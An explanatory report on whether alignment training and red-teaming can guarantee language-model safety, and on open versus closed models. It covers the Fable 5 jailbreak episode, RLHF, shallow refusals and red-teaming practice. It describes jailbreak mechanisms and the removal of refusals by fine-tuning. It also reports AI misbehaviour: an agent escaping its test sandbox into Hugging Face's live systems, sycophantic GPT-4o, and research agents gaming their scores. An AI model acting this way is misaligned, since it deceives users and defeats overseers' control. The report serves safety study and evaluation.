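# Whether internal red-teaming and alignment training can make AI models safe, and whether open development is safer

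## The two claims in dispute and the terms they use

Before release, companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse dangerous requests and then attack them to find the requests that still get through. The refusals come from alignment training, which is any training after pre-training that steers a model towards responses its developer prefers. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The attacks are called red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find flaws before others do. Red-teaming is internal when the developer runs it or hands it to contractors whom it selects and binds to secrecy. Developers present the results as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Critics answer that neither step can guarantee safety, and some of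 them conclude that open development, in which outsiders are free to study and alter the models, would be safer.

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows how the argument usually starts. Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, released the model on 9 June 2026. Another version, Mythos 5, ran on the same underlying model and, according to the company, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners and put heavy safeguards on Fable 5. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, whether inside the model (refusal training) or around it (filters, monitoring, account bans). Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's launch statement, which said the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Anthropic backed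 this claim with internal red-teaming and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

Three days later the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after the company trained a new classifier (a separate, usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers). Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

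Critics can point out that extensive testing missed a bypass that a group of outsiders found within days. But Anthropic had never claimed that nobody would find anything. On the day of the shutdown, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect jailbreak resistance is probably out of reach for every developer at present. Anthropic also disputed how much the bypass mattered. When it repeated the Amazon work on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The episode also does not test *internal* red-teaming alone, because the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms took part in the thousands of hours of attacks before launch and missed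 the bypass too.

### Jailbreaks, evidence and guarantees

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it counts a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only those requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers worry about most, can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic classes the Amazon finding as minor and says that, as of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the government gave no details of its concern in its directive, so there is no official assessment to compare with the company's.

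Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which the attack succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly. If an attack works on one in ten tries for each request on a list, its success rate is 10% per attempt, but close to 100% per request when the attacker can keep trying.

The disagreement over Fable 5 was largely about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If weaker models that anyone can use would have found the same vulnerabilities, a bypass that exposes them adds little risk. Defenders of open release also rely on this reasoning, so it is not specific to either side.

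A safety guarantee is much stronger than anything Anthropic offered. It is a claim that a failure cannot occur, or stays below a stated rate, for all inputs, including hostile ones. Evidence of safety is anything that gives reason to expect fewer or milder failures, such as a thousand hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, or a low attack success rate on a fixed list of requests. Evidence comes in degrees, but a single working jailbreak refutes the claim that a failure cannot occur. It does not refute a claim about rates, but rates are unreliable when the inputs are hostile, because an attacker does not pick requests at random and will keep reusing the one phrasing in a million that works. The figure of "over 99%" for the new classifier is evidence that a hasty reader could mistake for a guarantee. It concerns one known technique and does not guarantee the same result against the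 next.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which store what the model has learned. Who is allowed to hold the weights determines what outsiders can examine and what the developer can still control.

| Kind of model | What outsiders get | What outsiders can change | What the developer can do after release | Examples |
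|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through the developer's own service | Little, unless the developer sells a customisation service | Monitor use, add filters, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Claude, most of OpenAI's GPT models |
| Open-weight | The trained parameters, to download and run | Anything, including the refusals | Publish a better version, but not recall old copies | Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma |
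| Open-source | The parameters plus the training data, code and recipe | Anything, and they can also repeat the training | The same as for an open-weight model | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

Companies and journalists often use "open-source" for both open-source and open-weight models, but the difference matters for safety testing. A test is informative only if its questions were not in the model's training data. Outsiders can verify this for an open-source model, but not for one whose developer published only the weights.

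### Why the second claim does not follow from the first

The first claim is that alignment training and internal red-teaming cannot guarantee safety. The second is that open, iterative development is safer. People often state the two together, as though the first supported the second.

The first claim is about whether a single method meets an absolute standard, whereas the second compares two ways of developing AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that one determined attacker in a thousand gets what he wants from a closed model and one in ten gets it from an open-weight model. The closed model is safer, though neither is guaranteed to be safe. If the figures were swapped, the open model would be safer, still without a guarantee. The first claim is true in both cases, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two models.

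Getting from one to the other requires further empirical premises. People who hold the weights would have to find flaws that both internal testers and outsiders using the developer's service would miss. The Amazon researchers broke a closed model without having its weights, so outside scrutiny doesn't require open weights. Someone would then have to repair the flaws, and users would have to move to the repaired version. Finally, the benefit would have to exceed whatever attackers gain from having the weights too.

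Developers of open models also use alignment training and red-teaming, and the first claim applies more strongly to their models. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small set of examples, and fewer than a hundred examples can be enough to undo its refusals. Openness alone also does not ensure that flaws get fixed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a security firm, spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and produced a version that gave instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot but had received no reply. Anthropic had responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier in under three weeks. Two cases cannot show how closed and open developers respond in general, and Moonshot may have acted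 without announcing it. But even if Moonshot released a new version, the copies already downloaded would not change.

Open development is also distinct from iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what is learned from real use to correct the next step. A company can do this with closed models, as OpenAI does. A developer of open-weight models can also release in steps, though it will see much less of how people use each one. Evidence that developers learn from gradual release is therefore not evidence for publishing weights.

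In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) give the fullest version of the argument that connects the two claims. The two, who work in security studies at Charles University in Prague, argue that training a model on human preferences makes it good at following instructions, but would count as a safety procedure only if those preferences were enough to remove every unsafe capability, and people's preferences are incomplete and inconsistent. They also argue that red-teaming cannot find all the remaining gaps, because testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs, and that more rounds of training and testing do not change this. In their account, these tools cannot provide the guarantees policymakers want, so companies rely on "security practices", routines of testing and public statements that make safety claims acceptable without proving them. Spelda and Stritecky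 propose wider participation in testing, small models that each serve a single field and so have fewer behaviours to check, and a preference for fully open-source base models wherever auditability comes first. They do not claim that open models resist misuse better, and they concede that alignment and red-teaming give even less assurance for open models than for commercial chatbots and that misuse of open models remains hard to prevent.

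They link the two claims by arguing that open models are easier to audit and that more people can take part in judging them. That is a real advantage, but it concerns a different kind of safety from the one that jailbreaks cast doubt on.

### Three things called safety

One meaning of "safety" is resistance to misuse. A model is safe in this sense if a person who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon can't get it from the model. Jailbreaks are evidence only about this kind of safety.

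A second meaning concerns the model's own conduct when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "human misuse" and "misaligned AI" as separate kinds of failure, the latter covering systems that act against their users' intentions or undermine human control. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* describes a case from July 2026, in which an agent (a system that carries out tasks through a chain of actions) built on OpenAI's models escaped from its sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user was involved, so perfect refusal of harmful requests would not have addressed the problem. Equally, a model that gave in to every jailbreak might never do such a thing unprompted. The Kimi case is closer to the border between the two meanings. Mindgard's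 founder was most struck that the model went on producing dangerous material without further prompting, but it did so only after the firm had jailbroken it, which leaves open how it behaves with ordinary users.

The third meaning of safety is fairness to the people affected, and Spelda and Stritecky's remedies make most sense under this meaning. Alignment training often draws on the preferences of some social groups and not others, and a red team of academics, company staff and hired crowd-workers may overlook failures that affect people unlike themselves. A model can refuse every request for a weapon and still be unfair in this way. Spelda and Stritecky write that, until real guarantees exist, wider participation should make security practices "at least equitable". Their remedy is therefore aimed mainly at fairness, although their argument starts from the failure to guarantee safety in every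 sense.

### Who holds which position in 2026

Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla support openness. All three signed the July 2026 letter that appeared as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to every kind of developer, wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026). Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues more sharply against relying on closed models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) points out that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people it fears most were never customers. This is a fair point about the limits of closed models, but it does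 not apply when the attacker is a customer. Ai2 is not listed as a signatory, but it belongs on this side because of what it publishes. The ATOM Project's 2025 survey of American model builders describes it as the open-source leader.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote for Anthropic the same month that he opposes a ban on open weights. He wants restrictions to be based on risk, with mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

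OpenAI is harder to place. It keeps its leading models closed and defends iterative deployment, arguing that AI improves gradually and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI also signed the letter, some time after the first companies. It did not join the alliance that Nvidia set up three days after the letter to share open security tools. In its account of its safety principles, OpenAI says that before publishing the weights of increasingly capable models, the developer should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify them.

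## How alignment training works and where it leaves gaps

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained, and it continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have since added to the procedure, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same sequence of steps for ChatGPT.

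### From example answers to a reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some of the prompts came from the contractors and others from customers. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3, its base model at the time, on these examples. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

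A contractor then ranked four to nine of the fine-tuned model's answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The reward should be higher for answers that people like better.

The reward gets its meaning from a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

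P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose A 82% of the time. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the contractor's choice. If the contractor chose A, the loss is about 0.20. If the contractor chose B, it is about 1.70, and training moves the two rewards closer together.

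The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward therefore shows only how an answer compares with its alternatives, and the scale has no threshold at which answers become safe.

### From the reward model to the finished assistant

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges these answers. The training maximises the average of

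r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_start(y|x) is the probability given by the starting model, which is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI included it because training a model to maximize reward without a limit leads to answers that the reward model overrates.

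This objective has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses to study how RLHF changes behaviour. In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose A and B from the example above are the only possible answers and the starting model gives them equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 82% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.5, it gives A 95% of the time, so a lighter penalty turns a majority preference into nearly uniform behaviour. B's probability shrinks as the gap in rewards grows, but it never reaches zero.

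Several later methods change some of these steps. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human judgement about harm with the judgement of a model that compares answers against written principles. Deliberative alignment is meant for models that write out their reasoning before answering. As Spelda and Stritecky describe it, a reward model with access to the developer's safety policies selects good examples for fine-tuning and later scores answers during reinforcement learning, so that the model being trained learns to use the relevant policy in its reasoning. All three methods still train on a limited set of prompts and depend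 on a person's or a model's judgement of the answers.

### Flawed preferences and flawed rewards

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high, and it is close to the rate among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. Even so, the label on roughly one comparison in four depended on who made it. More than 96% of the prompts were in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

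The group's tastes carried over to other people to some extent. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the choices of the remaining contractors with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. But if no prompt raises a certain kind of harm, the rankings contain no direct information about it.

A bias that raters share is harder to notice than disagreement between them, because their ratings match. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues prove that a little optimisation makes a model more sycophantic whenever answers that agree with a user's mistake get higher rewards, on average, than answers that correct it. Raters who like agreement can produce this gap in rewards. The increase in sycophancy is very small if the starting model almost always corrects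 the user, because there is little agreement to amplify. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible, but a developer can apply it only after learning of the bias.

ChatGPT users saw an example of this in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been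 limiting sycophancy. The model behaved this way without being attacked, in part because it had learned to give users what they had rated highly.

Even with consistent and unbiased raters, the reward model can still go wrong, because it has to score answers to new prompts, which nobody has ranked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models often pick up features that merely accompany good answers and miss what caused people to prefer them. Length is a familiar example. In tests on mathematical reasoning, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers. The same paper presents a reward model whose scores hardly changed with length, so developers can correct this error once they know which feature to look for.

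The drift penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model, but it also keeps the trained model close to a starting model that learned harmful information in pre-training. A developer who weakens the penalty to make harmful answers less likely also increases the effect of the reward model's mistakes.

### Helpfulness, refusal and the reach of safety training

After the first wave of ChatGPT jailbreaks, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work that researchers still use. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that brings these aims into conflict. The conflict had already appeared in InstructGPT. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI's contractors were to put helpfulness first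 during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that training the model to refuse would involve difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

Developers have since made those decisions, but the two aims still conflict. If training punishes every doubtful answer, the model refuses harmless questions. Punishing those refusals teaches it to give people the benefit of the doubt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, finds evidence that safety training can lower usefulness under particular conditions, but not that it always must.

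The other explanation, "mismatched generalisation", is that pre-training uses far more text, and far more varied text, than safety training does, so a model understands many kinds of input on which it has never practised refusing. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This broad ability to follow instructions is useful, but refusals may not generalise as widely. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 would still answer harmful requests that their developers had used in red-teaming, once an attacker had changed the wording or form.

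Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the first problem, because the conflict lies in what the training optimises. For the second, they called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model's other abilities. Their test results are dated, since both models are more than three years old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates their explanation and reports new evidence that safety training generalises less well than capability.

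### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied where in an answer a refusal comes from. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

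Qi and colleagues then tested the base versions of both models, which had received no safety training, by starting their answers with a refusal phrase of a few words. Without the phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective phrase, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, almost as low as those of the safety-trained versions. Base models learn from their training text that a sentence beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to give the instructions.

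To see whether safety training relies on this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with those of its base version at every position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the same quantity the drift penalty measures on average. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards. So if an answer begins without a refusal, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

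The training procedure explains much of this. People who write example answers to harmful requests refuse at once, because it would be odd to start explaining a crime and then decline. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the answers that the model produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a further, mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes a model most where its predictions are uncertain. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest with some confidence, so training on the later words changes it little. Their proof assumes almost complete confidence. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply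 after the opening but levelled off at around a half, which they treat as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

A model with shallow refusals can still register harm later in its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, if researchers read them at suitable points, but ordinary training doesn't reliably make the model stop in response. Other researchers have found that refusal is concentrated in small parts of the network as well as at the start of the answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises work in which one group traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text), and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons. These findings come from particular models,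 and *EvalSafetyGap* warns that they suggest some refusal behaviour is modular, not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

Better training can make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting model often resisted common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Lyu and colleagues think that depth alone is the wrong target, because a model can turn harmful at any point, even after a long refusal, and should learn to recover whenever that happens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as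 shallow, and proposes having the model assess a request before deciding how to respond. Outsiders cannot tell how far this applies to the leading closed models, because they would need to compare the base model with the finished one.

### Adapting a model and securing it

Spelda and Stritecky call RLHF "domain adaptation", meaning that it adapts a base model to a particular use but does not make it secure. They draw their account of bad preferences and misgeneralising reward models largely from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). They add that nobody can cover every harmful capability of such a general system.

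The mathematics supports them on guarantees, because in the exact solution above, training makes an answer less likely but never impossible. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request only with a refusal or a harmful answer, and the two start out equally likely. If the refusal has a reward ten points higher and β = 1, the model still gives the harmful answer about once in 22,000 tries. A service that received a million such requests would give about 45 harmful answers, even if the preferences and reward model were flawless. Real training only approximates this solution, and an attacker will look for inputs on which the reward gap is small or favors the harmful answer.

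Their demand that training remove every unsafe capability is too strict, though. A model that knows how to make a poison but never tells anyone is safe from this kind of misuse, so its safety depends on how reliably it refuses. The remaining knowledge still matters because it makes refusal the model's only safeguard, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The description of alignment training as adaptation to a product also fits InstructGPT better than its successors, because Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first. By 2025, OpenAI said it considered safety when choosing reward signals, along with correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's figures, which Wei and colleagues cite, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Wei and colleagues still jailbroke GPT-4, but it would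 have refused an ordinary user's harmful requests much more often.

Adaptation can therefore make a model safer, but how much safer depends on the type of failure. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers that should have relied only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It did not improve significantly over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

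### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

More recently, researchers have targeted failures one by one and checked whether the improvements carry over to new tests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that fine-tunes models against specific safety problems with little human help. The agent lowered failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

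The broadest test of this approach so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme. The researchers set teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

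The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. A model that goes from 50% to 90% on a test, for example, has closed 80% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a standard set of test questions that the agents had never seen, and the improvement held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Models treated with the new methods did better than untreated models in almost every comparison.

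These reductions in failure rates are real, and they count against Spelda and Stritecky's argument if it is read as claiming that alignment training only improves the product. But they are averages on chosen tests, and the best result still left 4% of the gap open, while the weakest left 74%. The jailbreak tests used three known kinds of attack, and the Petri audits that checked the winning methods ran for at most five turns, whereas a determined attacker can study the retrained model for weeks. Most of the target models had two to four billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, although later runs on models of 32 and 72 billion also reduced the ten failures together.

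The comparison with people also calls for caution. The best automated method beat the experienced safety researchers' best idea on all seven failures for which they had proposed one. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that picking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards, and they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

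In an experiment closer to a commercial setting, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% figure is probably too high because the search used Petri scores to choose the best version. The 72% figure is at least as informative for the dispute about guarantees, since it means full commercial training left more than a quarter of the gap on this measure.

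Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues point to consistency training, a 2025 method against sycophancy and jailbreaks that, according to later work, can also reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. They therefore had Sonnet 5 address all ten failures at once and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. They did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models also undergo.

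A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and the researchers excluded these attempts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a worry that such monitoring doesn't address. Much alignment research has no clear score, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then trust a model they had failed to align. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and chose failures that existing tests can measure. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for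 anyone to build one.

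## How internal red-teaming works and what it misses

Developers use red-teaming to find many of the failures that no benchmark yet covers, and they often turn what they find into new tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a similar sequence of steps.

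### A campaign from plan to report

A red-teaming campaign begins with a threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt. OpenAI's staff usually make the first choices about what to test, because they have seen the early test results and know how the company built the model. In cybersecurity, for example, they might ask whether the model reduces the money or expertise an attacker needs. The priorities depend on the product. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures.

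Developers choose testers based on the threat model. OpenAI invites academic groups, specialists in the relevant fields, and firms that attack AI systems professionally. Anthropic works with Thorn on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections. For its first experiments in 2022, before it had released Claude, Anthropic instead hired crowdworkers and let them decide what kinds of attack to try.

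OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will attack. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options:

| Version | What the developer can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | It is awkward to use and may understate the finished model's abilities |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether refusals hold, and what later training has added | Its safety differs from that of the product |
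| Unreleased, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether some of the surrounding safeguards hold too | It may lack the live service's monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | How all the defences work together | Users already have access |

Testers also need instructions. Open-ended instructions help them search for unknown risks, while a list of topics and attackers helps them check for known ones. Some testers get API access, which lets them send prompts automatically. Others use the ordinary chat window and see what a customer would see.

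Human testers write attacks, save each prompt with the model's answer, rate how serious the result is and explain the rating. A language model can then turn a few successful prompts into hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic also uses one model to invent attacks, then fine-tunes a model on the results so that it resists similar attacks. The company can then repeat the process to find new attacks.

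OpenAI's staff decide which answers count as failures by comparing them with the company's policies. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. An invited tester may find an answer unacceptable, but the company makes the final decision.

OpenAI turned red-team findings on DALL-E 3 into a reusable test. Open-ended red-teaming had exposed gaps that included sexually explicit pictures and images of self-harm. OpenAI took the testers' prompts on selected topics and had GPT-4 write similar ones. In DALL-E 3, a language model writes the request sent to the image generator, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it sufficiently. OpenAI can repeat a test like this after every change, far more cheaply than it can reassemble the red team.

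Red-teaming sometimes finds failures that no attacker caused. Testers who spoke with GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then added safeguards and built a test that detects when the model departs from the preset voices.

The last step is the report. With each major release, OpenAI publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 70 pages on jailbreaks, false statements, deception and other subjects before its chapter on dangerous capabilities.

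OpenAI calls its invited testers external because they do not work for the company, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make the results more trustworthy. But OpenAI selects the testers, decides which version of the model they see and chooses what goes into the system card. If the testers have also agreed to keep their findings secret, they count as internal, however independent their judgement, because the public learns only what the company passes on. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers can use a new jailbreak if it gets out before the developer has fixed it.

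### Vague aims and uneven reports

People use "red-teaming" for such different activities that a regulator learns very little from the word alone. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) concluded this in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* after examining six exercises and 104 research papers. They found the exercises by searching for reports and news stories. Five each tested one company's model: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where visitors attacked models from several companies.

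For each exercise, the researchers asked who the testers were, what they were looking for, which version of the model they attacked, what resources they had and what came of the results. The answers varied widely. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to plan further ones. One exercise looked for risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, but only one led to a published full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. Outsiders often could not tell whether the company had adequately fixed the problems its testers found.

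The research papers varied just as much. Feffer and colleagues counted 69 that dealt only with harms people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 that dealt only with harms nobody would accept, such as leaks of private data. They think the disputed harms get too much attention. But their sorting is debatable. They classed bomb-building instructions as a disputed harm because some people would accept such an answer in some contexts, whereas developers treat help with weapons as one of the gravest risks.

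Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They do not dismiss the practice, because in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do good work that they never publish, so the study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of how well they test. All six exercises took place before 2024.

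Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. It wrote in 2024 that developers may test for the same threat in different ways, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems objectively. It asked governments to pay for technical standards and to set up a certification process for firms that do red-teaming. OpenAI's long system cards partly address the complaint about disclosure, but each company still decides which tests to run and which results to publish.

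### Who does the testing

A red team tends to find the failures that its members know how to look for and have time to reach. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to provoke, so harder attacks may have gone untried. Experts had fewer limits, and two companies tested for six or seven months before release. But Spelda and Stritecky argue that repeating a campaign does not necessarily widen its coverage if the developer assembles the team in the same way.

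Anthropic concedes that most of its red-teaming takes place in English and from a US perspective. It has tried to correct this, for instance through a project with Singapore's government in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. The 2023 DEF CON red-teaming event, to which Anthropic contributed a model, drew thousands of people, many without technical training.

More varied testers would help most with failures such as bias, which the people affected may notice first. They would help less with biological weapons, where few people can tell whether an answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues expect the shortage of qualified testers to get worse, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge.

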